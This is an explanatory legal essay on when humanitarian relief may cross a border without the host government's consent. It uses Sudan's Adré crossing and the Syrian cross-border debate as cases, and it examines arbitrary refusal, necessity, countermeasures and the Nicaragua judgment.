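# Cross-border humanitarian aid without the consent of the host government

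## Why relief needs a government's permission

Cross-border humanitarian aid is food, medicine and other relief that enters an area directly from a neighbouring country, usually because war has cut the area off. International law normally requires the consent of the host government, which is the recognised government of the state the aid would enter, whether or not it controls the area. Some governments refuse, and others agree but then hold up the trucks. Since the Nigerian civil war of the late 1960s, relief organisations and foreign states have tried many ways to get around a refusal, from night flights to Security Council resolutions. Lawyers still disagree about which of these are legal.

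One such refusal came in Sudan's civil war. In February 2024 the Sudanese army ordered aid agencies to stop using Adré, the main crossing from Chad into the western region of Darfur, where experts estimated that 440,000 people were on the brink of starvation by that summer. The army did not control Adré. Fighters from its enemy, the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF), stood 90 metres inside the border, while the army's headquarters were in Port Sudan, some 1,600 kilometres to the east. The United Nations obeyed because it regarded the army as Sudan's sovereign authority, and sent its trucks on a 300-kilometre detour north to Tine, a crossing controlled by a militia friendly to the army. Darfur needed thousands of truckloads of food, but only 320 got through Tine between February and late July, according to The Irish Times' *As starvation spreads in Sudan, military blocks aid trucks at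 border* (2024).

Hunger in Sudan rose steeply over those months, though the counts differ. The newspaper reported that the number of people at emergency levels rose from 1.7 million in February to 7 million in June. According to a United Nations record, Malta's delegate told the Security Council that it rose from 4.9 million to 8.5 million by July. The closure was only one cause. RSF fighters had also looted convoys and rampaged through the best farmland, and donors had pledged only half the money requested.

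### Sovereignty and the law of war

The UN deferred to a government that had lost control of the border because of sovereignty, a state's supreme authority over its territory and the people in it. A related rule, territorial integrity, forbids other states to enter or take any part of that territory without the state's agreement. UN General Assembly resolution 46/182 of 1991, which strengthened the UN's coordination of emergency relief, lists both among its guiding principles. It uses slightly softer wording for consent than for sovereignty, saying that states "must" fully respect the affected country's sovereignty and that aid "should" come with its consent.

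In wartime, humanitarian law also applies. This is the law of armed conflict, chiefly the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols of 1977. It covers relief operations that deliver supplies and services essential to civilians' survival, as long as they are meant only to help and aid is given by need alone. Lawyers call such relief impartial. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's lexicon on access, ICRC (2014), an impartial organisation disregards nationality, race, religion, class and politics and goes to the most urgent cases first. A convoy that fed only one side's supporters or carried hidden weapons would not qualify.

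Relief can reach rebel-held territory directly from a neighbouring country, as at Adré, or across the front line from government-held territory, which aid workers call cross-line aid. The Oxford lawyer Gillard (2013) points out in *The law regulating cross-border relief operations* that no treaty uses the term "cross-border" and that both routes need the host government's consent. Aid that starts abroad also needs the consent of the neighbouring country it leaves from.

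Whose agreement counts depends on the kind of emergency.

| Situation | Main text on relief | Whose consent |
|---|---|---|
| International war (state against state) | Additional Protocol I, article 70 | The state on whose territory people need the relief, and its enemy too if the convoy must cross land the enemy holds |
| Civil war (a state against an organised armed group, or such groups against each other) | Article 3 common to the Geneva Conventions; Additional Protocol II, article 18 | The state, on the usual reading, even for areas it has lost |
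| Occupation (one state holds another's territory by force) | Fourth Geneva Convention, article 59 | The occupying power, which must agree if people lack essentials |
| Natural disaster in peacetime | General Assembly resolution 46/182 (humanitarian law does not apply) | The affected state |

### The rule and its exceptions

The *Oxford Guidance on the Law Relating to Humanitarian Relief Operations* is the fullest statement of the rule. The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, commissioned this non-binding 2016 text from Dapo Akande and Gillard. A state has the first responsibility for meeting the needs of people in its territory, and the guidance treats this responsibility as part of sovereignty. Where the state fails to meet those needs, foreign governments, UN agencies and private charities may offer relief. Their offers are not interference in the conflict, and the state may not treat them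 as unfriendly acts.

However, an offer of relief does not give a right to deliver it. The Additional Protocols say that relief "shall be undertaken", but the same sentence makes it subject to the state's agreement. According to Gillard, delegates added that condition late in the negotiations in the 1970s to protect the receiving state's sovereignty. The article on civil wars was among the most hotly debated, because governments that disliked any outside regulation of their internal conflicts tended to equate relief with foreign help for rebels. The resulting compromise requires consent but forbids states from refusing it arbitrarily. A refusal is arbitrary if it breaks the state's other duties, goes further than a valid aim needs, or is unreasonable.

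Sovereignty and territorial integrity directly bind states and international organisations, including the UN, while a private charity is subject to the domestic law of the country where it works.

Lawyers disagree about whose consent is needed in a civil war when, as at Adré, an armed group holds the area and trucks can reach it from abroad without crossing government-held ground. Common article 3 lets an impartial body offer its services to "the Parties to the conflict" but does not say who must accept. Some lawyers, including Yves Sandoz and François Bugnion, infer that the government and the rebels have equal standing, so whichever side holds the area can accept alone. The OCHA guidance argues that the article's silence is weak support for so large an intrusion on sovereignty, and that article 3 would in any case help only impartial humanitarian bodies, not foreign states.

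Additional Protocol II is more explicit, calling for the consent of "the High Contracting Party concerned", meaning the state. Some argue that a government is not "concerned" if the convoy never passes through land it controls. According to the guidance, it is strange to call a state unconcerned by what happens on its own territory, and this reading would sometimes leave no state concerned at all, making the phrase redundant. The objection about redundancy seems weak, since the phrase would still apply to the many convoys that have to cross government-held land. The objection about territory is harder to answer. Both the guidance and the ICRC conclude that the state's consent is necessary even where it has lost control, though according to the guidance a government has fewer acceptable grounds for refusing relief to areas it does not hold.

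A state has no latitude to refuse in two situations. An occupying power must accept impartial relief when the people under its control lack essentials, although it may inspect the goods and choose among the organisations on offer. And the UN Security Council can adopt a binding decision that orders a state to consent or does away with the need for consent. It rarely does so. Most of the Council's calls for access are exhortations, which amount to an admission that the state still has to agree, and only in 2014, for Syria, did it first dispense with consent altogether. American officials wanted the same for Adré, but analysts expected Russia to veto it. (Gillard's article of 2013 counted one more case, the free passage of medical supplies, and of basic food for young children and expectant mothers, in wars between states. The later guidance does not list it among the exceptions.)

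### Permission on paper

A government that consents to relief still has many decisions to make. The ICRC distinguishes consent in principle to an organisation's presence and work from the duty that follows, which is to "allow and facilitate" rapid and unimpeded passage. This duty covers practical matters such as visas, customs, import licences, travel permits and instructions to soldiers at checkpoints. It arises from the consent, so an organisation that crosses without permission cannot invoke it, as Gillard notes.

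Governments also keep a right of control. They may search cargoes for weapons, set routes and hours that keep convoys away from the fighting, and hold medicines to safety standards. The OCHA guidance largely accepts such measures, sensibly reasoning that an inspection will often resolve a concern that would otherwise lead to a refusal. Officials must apply the measures in good faith and without preventing rapid delivery. But a government can also use the same forms and inspections to block aid it has formally approved, without having to defend a refusal.

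On 15 August 2024 Sudan's governing council announced that the Adré crossing from Chad would reopen for three months. The official papers contained little detail about the procedures, according to OCHA's *Sudan* (2024), a bulletin on the crossing. Within a week 15 of the 131 trucks at the border had gone through, and then the government stopped the rest until the UN agreed to new procedures. *Aid trucks trickle into Darfur as army pauses delivery ban* (Eltahir, 2024) reported that these included having Sudanese officials and soldiers at warehouses inside Chad. By then the World Food Programme, the UN's food agency, had moved enough food for 13,000 people and had food for another 500,000 ready to go.

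Traffic grew afterwards. More than 1,300 trucks carrying over 50,000 tonnes of aid crossed at Adré in the first eight months of 2026, according to OCHA's October 2026 press release *Sudan*. That is around 160 trucks a month, compared with about 60 a month carrying food through Tine during the closure. The permission is still short-term, and the latest renewal runs only from 1 October to 31 December 2026. The Sudanese foreign ministry announced it with a call to complete further "administrative and technical arrangements" for oversight, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Extends Opening of Adre Border Crossing for Humanitarian Aid* (2026).

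Even full clearance does not make a road safe. When Sudan granted the previous extension in June 2026, clashes near the Chadian border had already led some agencies to suspend work, according to Global Issues' *Sudan* (2026).

### Why governments and aid agencies both defend the rule

The first fear of governments at war is that aid routes carry arms. Sudan's army closed Adré after accusing the RSF of receiving support from the United Arab Emirates through Chad, according to DW's *Sudan*. Several western officials supported the accusation in a New York Times report republished by The Irish Times, saying that the Emirates were smuggling weapons and cash across that border. But the closure kept out only the UN's food. Arms and fighters kept entering elsewhere along the 1,400-kilometre frontier, and at Adré itself porters with donkey carts still delivered petrol for the RSF's gun trucks. The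 RSF raised the same fear about weapons on the road to the city of El Fasher, according to Dabanga's *Chad-Sudan border crossing challenges hamper humanitarian efforts*, so civilians in Darfur were caught between two armed forces that used the same excuse.

Governments also distrust the people who come with the aid. Gillard notes that some commentators accept a government's refusal when foreign staff could hamper military operations or when the government suspects them of favouring the other side. Foreigners with vehicles and satellite phones near a front line may be spies or be mistaken for them.

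Governments also worry about control of territory. Relief that arrives from abroad in a rebel area bypasses the government and can make the rebels look like the authority there. Offers of relief don't change the legal status of the parties, but that does little to reassure a government losing a war. Sudan's ambassador to the UN said that foreign countries predicting famine wanted a pretext "for international intervention". The ICRC acknowledges that this kind of suspicion has grown. It blames talk of humanitarian intervention and of the responsibility to protect (the principle, agreed by UN members in 2005, on protecting populations from genocide and other mass crimes), along with missions that mix military, political and relief aims.

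Aid agencies have their own reasons for keeping to the rule, most of them practical. A convoy is safe only if everyone with guns along the road has agreed to let it pass, so the ICRC also asks armed groups for consent, whether or not the law requires it. An agency that enters rebel territory without permission may lose its work in government-held areas, where there are usually hungry people too, and may bring restrictions on agencies that took no part. Governments elsewhere also notice when an agency enters without permission. Some of the ICRC's work, such as visiting prisoners, is impossible without an invitation. Gillard writes that for most organisations, whether to cross without consent is a policy decision informed by the law.

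These arguments matter a great deal to the UN, which works on every side of a war, but much less to a small charity with no staff or anything else to lose in the capital. Even at Adré, some aid workers and American officials said in private that the UN should press the army harder. Some wondered why the UN had not lined up trucks at the border for the world to see, as it had done at Gaza.

The consent at issue is the government's. Bahja Muhakar, a mother of three, travelled for six days from El Fasher to Chad because her family had nothing to eat; they had often lived on one shared pancake a day. Nobody asked her whether the aid trucks should cross the border. People who turn down help usually go without it themselves, so they can weigh the consequences. A host government that turns away relief refuses on behalf of other people, who may want it badly, and if they live under the government's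 enemy, their hunger may do the government no harm.

The law lets a government accept or refuse relief on behalf of the people in its territory because it has the first duty to look after them. The ICRC therefore concludes that if a government is unable or unwilling to meet that duty, it has no lawful ground to refuse an impartial organisation's offer to help. Sudan's government denied that it was failing in this duty. After experts had confirmed famine conditions in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people in North Darfur, its delegate told the Security Council that the reports were "not true".

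## When a refusal counts as arbitrary

The articles on relief in the Additional Protocols do not contain the word "arbitrary". Lawyers infer the ban on arbitrary refusal from the wording that relief "shall be undertaken" but is "subject to" the state's agreement or consent. They assume that every part of a treaty has some effect. The words "shall be undertaken" would have no effect if a government could refuse for any reason, and neither would the condition about consent if relief could go ahead without it. Lawyers therefore conclude that consent is necessary but that a government may not refuse it at will. Akande and Gillard (2016) give the fullest version of this argument in *Arbitrary Withholding of Consent to Humanitarian Relief Operations in Armed Conflict*, and it also underlies the guidance they wrote for OCHA.

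The argument seems sound, but it establishes only that there is a limit, not where it lies. The negotiating record of the 1970s helps a little. Michael Bothe, a German delegate, told the conference that states did not have "absolute and unlimited freedom to refuse" relief, and that they needed "valid reasons", not "arbitrary or capricious ones". The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and the Netherlands supported him, and nobody objected. Bothe later wrote in a legal commentary that a government must agree in principle but may refuse for compelling reasons, such as imperative military necessity. He was also one of the fifteen experts consulted on the OCHA guidance, so much of this evidence comes from one man, though the support of four governments adds some weight.

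The conference dropped a draft article on a warring state's duty to supply its own civilians because some delegations objected to being reminded of it. The OCHA guidance treats their objection as an admission that the duty exists, but the objection is weak evidence of that.

Later practice is clearer that consent must not be withheld arbitrarily. The UN's 1998 Guiding Principles on Internal Displacement state this explicitly, and the International Law Commission, the UN's body for developing international law, has drafted a parallel rule for disasters. The Security Council used similar language about Syria in 2013 and 2014 and about Yemen in 2015, declaring that arbitrary denial of access "can constitute a violation" of humanitarian law. The word "can" leaves open whether every arbitrary denial is a violation, but Akande and Gillard also list similar statements by the General Assembly on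 Syria, the Human Rights Council on South Sudan and the Human Rights Committee on Sudan. They conclude that states now generally accept the ban.

### Unmet need and an impartial offer

A refusal can be arbitrary only if civilians lack essential supplies that the party responsible for them is failing to provide, and someone able to run an impartial relief operation has offered to help. A government that is feeding people adequately, or has accepted enough help from elsewhere, may turn down further offers. A government may also refuse an organisation that favours one side. No relief organisation has a right to be the one that provides the aid.

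The treaties set slightly different thresholds of need. In wars between states, civilians need only be "not adequately provided" with essentials, while the threshold in civil wars is "undue hardship". Marina Sharpe, a law professor at Canada's Royal Military College Saint-Jean, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Humanitarian Assistance in International Law* (2026) that lawyers have paid too much attention to these thresholds. The Geneva Conventions separately let impartial organisations offer their services at any time, including before people run short. In her view, a government has even less room to refuse a preventive offer, because it cannot cite the absence of acute need.

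The practical case for this is strong, since help that arrives after malnutrition has set in is often too late to prevent lasting harm. The legal case looks weaker because the Conventions make such work subject to consent without adding that it "shall be undertaken". The limit on refusal therefore can't be derived from reading the two phrases together and has to rest on later practice. The ICRC's new commentary on the Fourth Geneva Convention says arbitrary refusal is forbidden here too, but Sharpe criticises it for concentrating on needs that nobody else can meet.

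In a hypothetical case, a government is fighting rebels who hold a town where food is short and the hospital has run out of surgical supplies. The government is sending neither, and a medical charity with a record of impartial work offers to bring both. The two conditions hold, so the government may not refuse arbitrarily. A refusal would be arbitrary if it breached another duty to the civilians, was unnecessary or disproportionate, or was unreasonable or unpredictable.

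### Breach of another duty

A government refuses aid arbitrarily if it lets food through but has soldiers take surgical kits off the trucks because the hospital might treat wounded rebels. Humanitarian law requires that the wounded and sick, including enemy fighters, receive the care their condition demands as fully and quickly as practicable, and it allows no distinction among them except on medical grounds. This applies even if some of the patients may fight again. The government may search the boxes for weapons, but it may not remove the surgical kits to keep them from wounded rebels. The hospital probably needs the same kits for civilians as well.

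The OCHA guidance lists other refusals that are arbitrary for the same reason. A government may not refuse food to starve civilians, or to punish them for what the armed group controlling their town has done. It also may not systematically refuse aid for regions whose ethnic groups it suspects of favouring the enemy. A refusal is also arbitrary if it denies people the minimum that human rights law guarantees, such as basic food and medical care. That last example could cover almost any serious shortage, and Akande and Gillard concede that there is limited guidance on exactly when a refusal violates these rights.

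Just Security's *Oxford Guidance on Humanitarian Relief Operations* raises a more technical objection to the example of starvation. The war crime of starving civilians includes wilfully impeding relief "as provided for under the Geneva Conventions". Since some refusals are lawful, a court trying the crime would first have to decide whether the refusal was unlawful. If that depends on whether the government meant to starve people, the definition is circular. The objection is fair for criminal trials, but both Protocols separately prohibit starvation as a method of warfare, so a refusal can break that rule without anyone first defining the crime. The article also points out that starvation is a much higher threshold than inadequate supply, so a government may be refusing unlawfully long before there is a famine.

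### Going further than the aim requires

Now suppose the army closes the road to the town for three days during an offensive. Keeping trucks out of a battle is a valid aim, and the guidance allows temporary restrictions on relief workers' movement in cases of imperative military necessity. The closure must also be no wider or longer than necessary. The refusal is probably lawful if the fighting is on that road, there is no other safe route, the town has enough supplies for three days, and the road then reopens.

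If an army closes a road to aid trucks for three days, it should let them use a second road if one is open. If patients will die without supplies within a day, it should look for a way to get at least the medical truck through. If the army keeps renewing the closure, a refusal that had a valid reason at first can become arbitrary as people's needs become severe. Akande and Gillard write that limits on time, place and type of goods must not exceed what is "absolutely necessary".

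Sudan's six-month closure of the Adré border crossing looks hard to defend on this ground. It kept out food but not arms, and inspecting the trucks would have disrupted relief far less.

The standard for arbitrariness comes largely from human rights law, particularly cases about detention and the use of lethal force by police. It may not carry over to a battlefield. A court can review a detainee's file fairly easily, but an army that closes a road will seldom show outsiders its plans. Aid agencies can therefore judge how long a closure lasts and how it affects local people more easily than they can judge the military reason for it.

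### Unreasonable or unexplained refusals

In a third version of the case, the government rejects the charity's whole offer and gives no reason. The OCHA guidance presumes that such a refusal is arbitrary unless the government shows otherwise. Nobody can check whether an unstated reason is valid, and a government could otherwise avoid the rest of the test by saying nothing. The government also knows why it refused, so it makes sense to ask it to explain.

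The government can rebut this presumption by showing, for example, that another agency is already supplying the town, or that the charity favoured the rebels in an earlier operation. If it says it closed the road because of fighting, the closure must be necessary and proportionate. According to Akande and Gillard, a government may not refuse simply because of sovereignty, national pride or the interests of the regime in power. Nor may it rely on a mistake of fact, such as denying that people are hungry without properly assessing their needs.

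A government has a fairly limited duty to explain a refusal. It need not reply to every offer individually, and a general public statement may be enough. It is unclear to whom the government owes its reasons. The International Law Commission, writing about disasters, said only that missing reasons "may act to support an inference" of arbitrariness. The OCHA guidance goes further by presuming arbitrariness when reasons are missing. It would treat an unanswered offer as accepted only in exceptional circumstances, such as when nobody can tell who represents the government.

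A government can easily avoid the presumption by citing "security" in a single sentence. But once it gives a reason, negotiators can ask which road is dangerous and when it will reopen, or propose an inspection.

### Free passage under Article 23

A government at war with another state might defend its removal of the surgical kits by citing an older rule, Article 23 of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949. The article requires states to give free passage to certain goods for another state's civilians, even an enemy's, but it heavily qualifies that duty. The Protocols, by contrast, make relief depend on consent.

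A state must let through medical supplies and religious objects "intended only for civilians", but it must let through essential food, clothing and tonics only if they are for children under fifteen, expectant mothers and maternity cases. On the plain wording, other civilians have no claim to food. These duties lapse if the state has serious reasons to fear that someone will divert the goods, that control of them will not be effective, or that the enemy's war effort or economy will gain a definite advantage. The last exception covers indirect gains. If foreign flour feeds the children of a besieged city, the enemy can use its own flour, or the labour that would have produced it, for something else.

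According to Just Security's *Significantly Diminished*, powerful states insisted on these exceptions because they were not ready to give up deprivation as a weapon. In its first commentary on the article, published in 1958, the ICRC conceded to critics that the article left blockading powers too much discretion.

The ICRC published a new commentary on the whole Convention in October 2025. Henckaerts, who heads the project, writes in *Protecting civilians in good faith* (2025) that it took five years of research and consultation. The commentary describes the importance of Article 23 as "significantly diminished". In it, the ICRC warns that a broad reading of the exception for economic advantage "would allow virtually any consignment to be blocked". Article 70 of Protocol I does not repeat the exceptions, so the ICRC considers that they no longer apply in any war the Protocol covers. It adds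 that the same "should" hold for states that have not joined the Protocol, because the newer rule has become customary law, which binds states through their general practice. The newer rule also protects all civilians and covers items such as bedding, shelter and sanitary supplies. Where a state still relies on an exception, the ICRC asks it to act proportionately.

Lawyers had good reason to want clarity on when a refusal is arbitrary. During the war in Gaza, the Lieber Institute's *Applicability of Article 23 of the Fourth Geneva Convention to Gaza* argued that Article 23 gives commanders "broad discretion" to stop supplies that Hamas fighters might use, and creates no duty to let fuel through. It also argued that the article on relief in Protocol II sets no specific limits on a party's right to refuse.

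The better answer to this, also given in Just Security, is that Article 23's wording applies the exceptions only to "the obligation" in its first paragraph. They are not a general licence to stop relief, so they cannot limit a duty that comes from another source, such as Protocol I or customary law. How much this helps people in a particular war depends on whether the state accepts that it has the other duty.

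Sharpe (2026), in *Article 23 and Humanitarian Relief*, calls the new ICRC commentary "an important clarification and a missed opportunity". Just Security also welcomes it but identifies several gaps. The ICRC makes clear that a state may not block medical supplies, including surgical kits, on the grounds that wounded fighters will receive them. But it does not say whether a state must let vaccines through when some will go to healthy fighters, even though unvaccinated fighters can endanger the civilians around them.

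The commentary leaves a larger gap on trade. Article 23 covers both commercial goods and relief, while the newer access rules cover only relief. The commentary therefore implies that the old article, with all its exceptions, still governs a merchant's lorry of flour. Just Security argues that the ban on starvation also protects commercial food, and that the ICRC should have said so. For a town that buys most of its food, this omission could matter more than anything in the commentary about aid convoys.

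### How firm the test is

The foreword to the OCHA guidance says that the text does not represent an official position of OCHA or the UN, and that the experts did not necessarily agree on every conclusion. A Just Security article calls it regrettable that OCHA did not adopt the text as its own, which would have given it more weight as evidence of customary law. The guidance is a respected expert report, but it is not binding and governments may ignore it.

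The treaties do not use the word "arbitrary", but this is a smaller problem than it looks. International tribunals have long used the word for conduct that nobody can justify, including conduct that is carefully thought out. It can therefore cover a government that starves a town on purpose, although it is an odd description of a planned act. When the guidance appeared, Just Security noted that the ICRC mostly spoke of "unlawful denial of consent" instead, although the ICRC's new commentary does use "arbitrary". Marco Sassòli, another of the experts consulted, doubted that it is efficient to open a negotiation with a general by telling him that he is acting arbitrarily.

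Watts (2019), in *Humanitarian Logic and the Law of Siege*, objects to the whole approach. He accepts that the guidance has admirable aims but thinks it puts them above the plain wording of the treaties and the intentions of the states that signed them. A siege works by isolating the enemy, and on the conventional view a besieging army may refuse relief without explanation. Watts recalls the siege of Gibraltar, which Spain began in 1779 and which lasted 1,323 days, partly because two British fleets broke through with supplies just as hunger was about to force a surrender. If states want to give up this method of warfare, he argues, they should change the law themselves.

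Gibraltar is not a very good example, because the first of those fleets brought soldiers as well as food and would not count as impartial relief today. Watts's argument about the negotiating record is also weak, since the American and British delegations both supported requiring valid reasons. He cites a British military manual of 2004 that makes relief to besieged areas depend on consent, but he also notes that the US Defense Department's manual now says that states "should not arbitrarily withhold consent". His criticism of the test's details is more convincing. The treaties' provisions on refusing relief do not mention proportionality or a duty to give reasons, and Akande and Gillard had to take both from other parts of international law.

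Vanhullebusch (2025), in *The Case for a Prohibition on Arbitrary Denial of Humanitarian Relief*, defends the ban, at least for civil wars, arguing that it would make the law on relief more effective by securing access for civilians and making the fighting parties more accountable. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the ban pointless, but it doesn't help much against Watts, because Vanhullebusch treats the prohibition as not yet established in custom or treaty. Akande and Gillard think it is already law. The evidence seems to favour them on the basic rule that a government needs a valid reason to refuse, but to favour the doubters on how fully the government must explain its refusal.

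No court routinely reviews refusals of relief. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states where it has jurisdiction, and the Lieber Institute notes that Israel's conduct over aid for Gaza has led to both litigation and an advisory opinion there. Akande and Gillard, writing in 2016, knew of no national or international court that had ruled on what makes a refusal arbitrary. The refusing government is therefore usually the first to judge its own reasons, and even a plainly arbitrary refusal does not automatically entitle others to deliver aid without consent.

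## What others may lawfully do after an arbitrary refusal

In April 2014 thirty-five international lawyers told the UN that it did not need the Syrian government's permission to send aid into Syria from Turkey and Jordan. In an open letter published by The Guardian (2014), they wrote that Damascus had refused for reasons the law does not allow, and that in such a case "the relief operation is lawful without consent". The UN rejected this a day later, saying it would need either Syria's approval or a stronger Security Council resolution, according to Reuters' *UN says needs Syrian government consent for cross-border aid deliveries* (2014). But the UN did not claim that the refusal was lawful, and its relief chief, Valerie Amos, had called it "arbitrary and unjustified".

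The lawyers and the UN disagreed about the legal effect of an unlawful refusal. Under English property law, if a lease requires the landlord's consent to sublet but says the landlord may not refuse unreasonably, a tenant who is unreasonably refused can sublet anyway. The lawyers thought Syria's refusal likewise had no legal effect, while the UN thought that Syria had broken the law but that its border was still legally closed.

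### An unlawful refusal is still a refusal

The OCHA guidance of 2016 supports the UN's view. A host government that arbitrarily refuses relief violates humanitarian law, and often human rights law, and is responsible for those violations. But the refusal does not make it lawful for a foreign state or UN agency to enter without consent. Entry, even if only into the airspace, still violates the host government's sovereignty and territorial integrity.

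A binding Security Council decision makes entry lawful. Without one, a state that enters must rely on a legal defence of necessity or countermeasures. Akande and Gillard expect these defences to succeed only in "extremely limited circumstances".

The structure of the law supports the view that an arbitrary refusal does not by itself allow others to enter without consent. The ban on arbitrary refusal belongs to humanitarian law, while the ban on entering another state's territory belongs to general international law, and the treaty articles on relief do not provide that breaking one suspends the other. Matyas (2020) notes in *Humanitarian Access through Agency Law in Non-International Armed Conflicts* that it is unclear whether an arbitrary refusal creates "constructive" consent, meaning consent that the law treats a government as having given when it did not. Disputes over relief also seldom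 reach a judge, so if arbitrary refusals were void, any foreign government could declare a refusal arbitrary and enter.

The best argument for the letter's position is that a ban on arbitrary refusal does little for hungry people if the government can still stop the aid trucks. That is a good reason to change the law, but the letter is less persuasive as an account of existing law because it cites no treaty article or judgment that allows others to deliver aid without consent after an arbitrary refusal.

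A government might also lose its right to object by staying silent. According to the guidance, it is unsettled whether a state that knows about a relief operation and does nothing for some time has acquiesced in it. A government can avoid this argument by protesting.

### Necessity

A state that pleads necessity argues that an otherwise unlawful act was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. The International Law Commission set out the conditions for this plea in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, and Akande and Gillard apply them to humanitarian relief.

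Two hypothetical cases show how strict they are. In both, a government at war has refused, without giving reasons, to allow any relief into a rebel-held district near its border, where people are starving. In the first, the neighbouring state sends unarmed cargo planes on one night to drop food on the district's main town. In the second, it runs trucks to the town for a year.

The danger need not threaten the neighbour's own interests. The guidance accepts that preventing severe and imminent suffering among civilians can be an essential interest of the international community as a whole. A town that is starving on the night of the air drops meets this condition. Truck deliveries may be harder to justify after a few months if they have relieved the hunger, since the neighbour would then have to show that starvation would soon return without them.

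A plea of necessity fails if a lawful alternative exists, such as sending the food through an organisation that the host government has already accepted. A neighbouring state can probably show that it had no alternative on one particular night. This is harder to show over a year, because the host government can undermine the plea with a small concession. If it lets one convoy a week into the district, the neighbouring state has to prove that the convoy is not enough to keep people alive.

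**No serious harm to the other state.** Territorial integrity is an essential interest of the host government. Akande and Gillard think that a brief violation, such as an air drop, arguably does not harm it seriously. An operation causes serious harm if it involves controlling territory or contributes to the government's inability to regain control. A year of truck deliveries brings warehouses, foreign staff and standing arrangements with the rebels over roads and security, all of which could help the rebels to govern. After a year, the deliveries may well have contributed to keeping the government out. That would be serious harm even if, as the neighbour could fairly reply, the government had lost the district before the first truck arrived.

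Necessity can never excuse the threat or use of force. A state may not escort cargo planes with fighter jets ready to attack air defences, or trucks with soldiers prepared to shoot their way through a checkpoint. The Commission also denies the plea of necessity to a state that contributed to the emergency, which could exclude a neighbour that had armed the rebels.

The single night of air drops can therefore qualify, though even here the guidance says only "arguably". The truck route probably cannot qualify, except perhaps in its first weeks.

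The law is most lenient towards the operation that feeds the fewest people. A person needs roughly half a kilogram of dry food a day, so a town of 50,000 needs 25 tonnes. Four planes carrying 15 tonnes each would supply it for two or three days. By comparison, trucks carried an average of more than 200 tonnes of aid a day through Adré in the first eight months of 2026, according to OCHA's figures.

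### Countermeasures

Foreign states can always respond to an arbitrary refusal with unfriendly but lawful steps, such as public criticism or cutting development aid. A countermeasure, by contrast, is a temporary, non-forcible act that would otherwise be unlawful and is meant to make another state stop breaking the law.

A state that takes countermeasures has to prove that the refusal was unlawful. If the government turns out to have had a valid reason for refusing, the state that took the countermeasures has broken the law. A state that pleads necessity has to prove only that the danger was extreme and that the other conditions for necessity were met.

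Normally only a state injured by the violation may take countermeasures, and hunger in another country does not usually qualify as such an injury. The OCHA guidance instead relies on "third party" countermeasures, which respond to breaches of duties owed to the international community as a whole, including some under humanitarian law. Akande and Gillard call the idea "increasingly accepted", but the International Law Commission left the question open in 2001, so a cautious government would not rely on this argument alone.

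Another difficulty is that countermeasures are supposed to put pressure on the state that is breaking the law, whereas a neighbour that delivers food is doing that state's job for it. Under the guidance, the delivery can still qualify if the neighbour means to induce the government to comply, and if the operation is temporary and will stop once the government does so. This reasoning fits the trucks better than the air drops, because the neighbour can announce that its trucks will keep coming until the government opens a route of its own, while the air drops are over before the government has had time to change its mind.

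The response must also be proportionate to the violation. Since territorial integrity is central to being a state, the guidance allows unauthorised entry only in the most extreme cases, where the refusal is a particularly serious breach with severe consequences. Deliberately starving the district would meet that standard, but a few weeks' delay in issuing visas would not. As with necessity, the response may not involve force.

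On this reasoning, sending aid trucks across the border for a year is at least arguably lawful, provided the refusal also lasts for a year. But the guidance's final conclusion is narrower and gives little support for a long operation. It allows only temporary operations for people in extreme need, where no alternatives exist and the operation does not seriously harm territorial integrity. The last two conditions come from the doctrine of necessity, and Akande and Gillard do not explain why they should also limit countermeasures.

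The UN has less freedom than a state. An international organisation must act within its own rules, and these may prevent it from using a defence it could otherwise use. It can take countermeasures against a member for breaking the organisation's rules only if those rules provide for them. This may be one reason the UN was cautious in 2014.

### Private organisations and the Nicaragua judgment

The international rules on sovereignty do not directly bind private charities. A charity that crosses a border without permission does not necessarily violate international law, and it does not need to plead necessity. Church groups had this advantage when they flew food into Biafra in the late 1960s.

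A charity that enters without consent may still be breaking the host government's laws on immigration, customs and registration. DW reported in 2014 that relief groups entering Syria from neighbouring countries without approval risked losing their licence to work there. Staff may also face arrest. According to the OCHA guidance, unauthorised relief workers and their supplies keep their civilian status, so soldiers may not attack them but have no duty to help them pass.

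Foreign governments that don't want to send their own trucks across the border can pay a charity that is willing to cross. The International Court of Justice ruled on a related question in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The United States had supported the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and in 1985 Congress approved $27 million for them in what it called humanitarian assistance. The court held that "strictly humanitarian aid" to people or forces in another country is not unlawful intervention, whatever their politics. But the aid must serve the purposes of the Red Cross, such as relieving suffering, and must go without discrimination to everyone in need, not only to the contras and their dependants.

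Supporters of unauthorised relief often rely on this judgment because the judges also said that such aid is not "in any other way contrary to international law". However, the judges were considering support for an armed group, not a foreign state's relief convoys, and they also held that unauthorised flights by another state's aircraft directly infringe sovereignty. The judgment is therefore good authority for funding an impartial charity that works on both sides of a war, but much weaker authority for sending in an air force to drop food.

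### Rebel-held areas next to a border

The open letter of 2014 also contained an argument that did not depend on whether Syria's refusal was arbitrary. Opposition groups controlled many of the areas in question, and in the lawyers' view the consent of whoever controls the area that the aid passes through "is all that is required by law". If they were right, aid in those areas did not legally require the Syrian government's consent.

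In *In Syria, Practical Barriers to Humanitarian Aid Remain Stronger Than Legal Ones*, Labbé (2014) welcomed the letter as support for a "progressive" reading of humanitarian law. The view has lasted, and a report for the American Relief Coalition for Syria (2022) argued that the Security Council's authorisation, dating from resolution 2165 of 2014, was by then only one of several legal bases for continuing aid into Syria.

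Akande and Gillard reject the argument for the textual reasons given earlier, but they concede that a government has fewer grounds for refusing aid to areas it does not control. The OCHA guidance does not list those grounds, though some can be inferred. A government that has no troops in an area and cannot reach the people there can hardly argue that aid trucks will obstruct its troops or that it is already feeding the population. It can still object that the trucks may carry weapons or that it is about to attack along the route.

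This concession helps less than it seems to. States have fewer valid reasons to refuse aid, so more refusals will be arbitrary, but even an arbitrary refusal does not make it lawful to bring aid across the border without consent. Under the guidance, armed groups are also responsible for feeding the civilians under their control if the state fails to do so, yet they may not accept food from abroad on their own authority.

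Matyas looks for a solution in agency law, the branch of private law that governs when one person may act for another. A government that accepts or refuses relief can be thought of as an agent for its people. An agent owes loyalty to the person it represents and abuses its position if it uses it against that person's interests. The law also sometimes lets a stranger act on someone's behalf in an emergency. In one case Matyas cites, from 1874, a horse arrived at an English railway station with nobody there to collect it. The railway company paid for a stable, and the court made the owner repay the cost.

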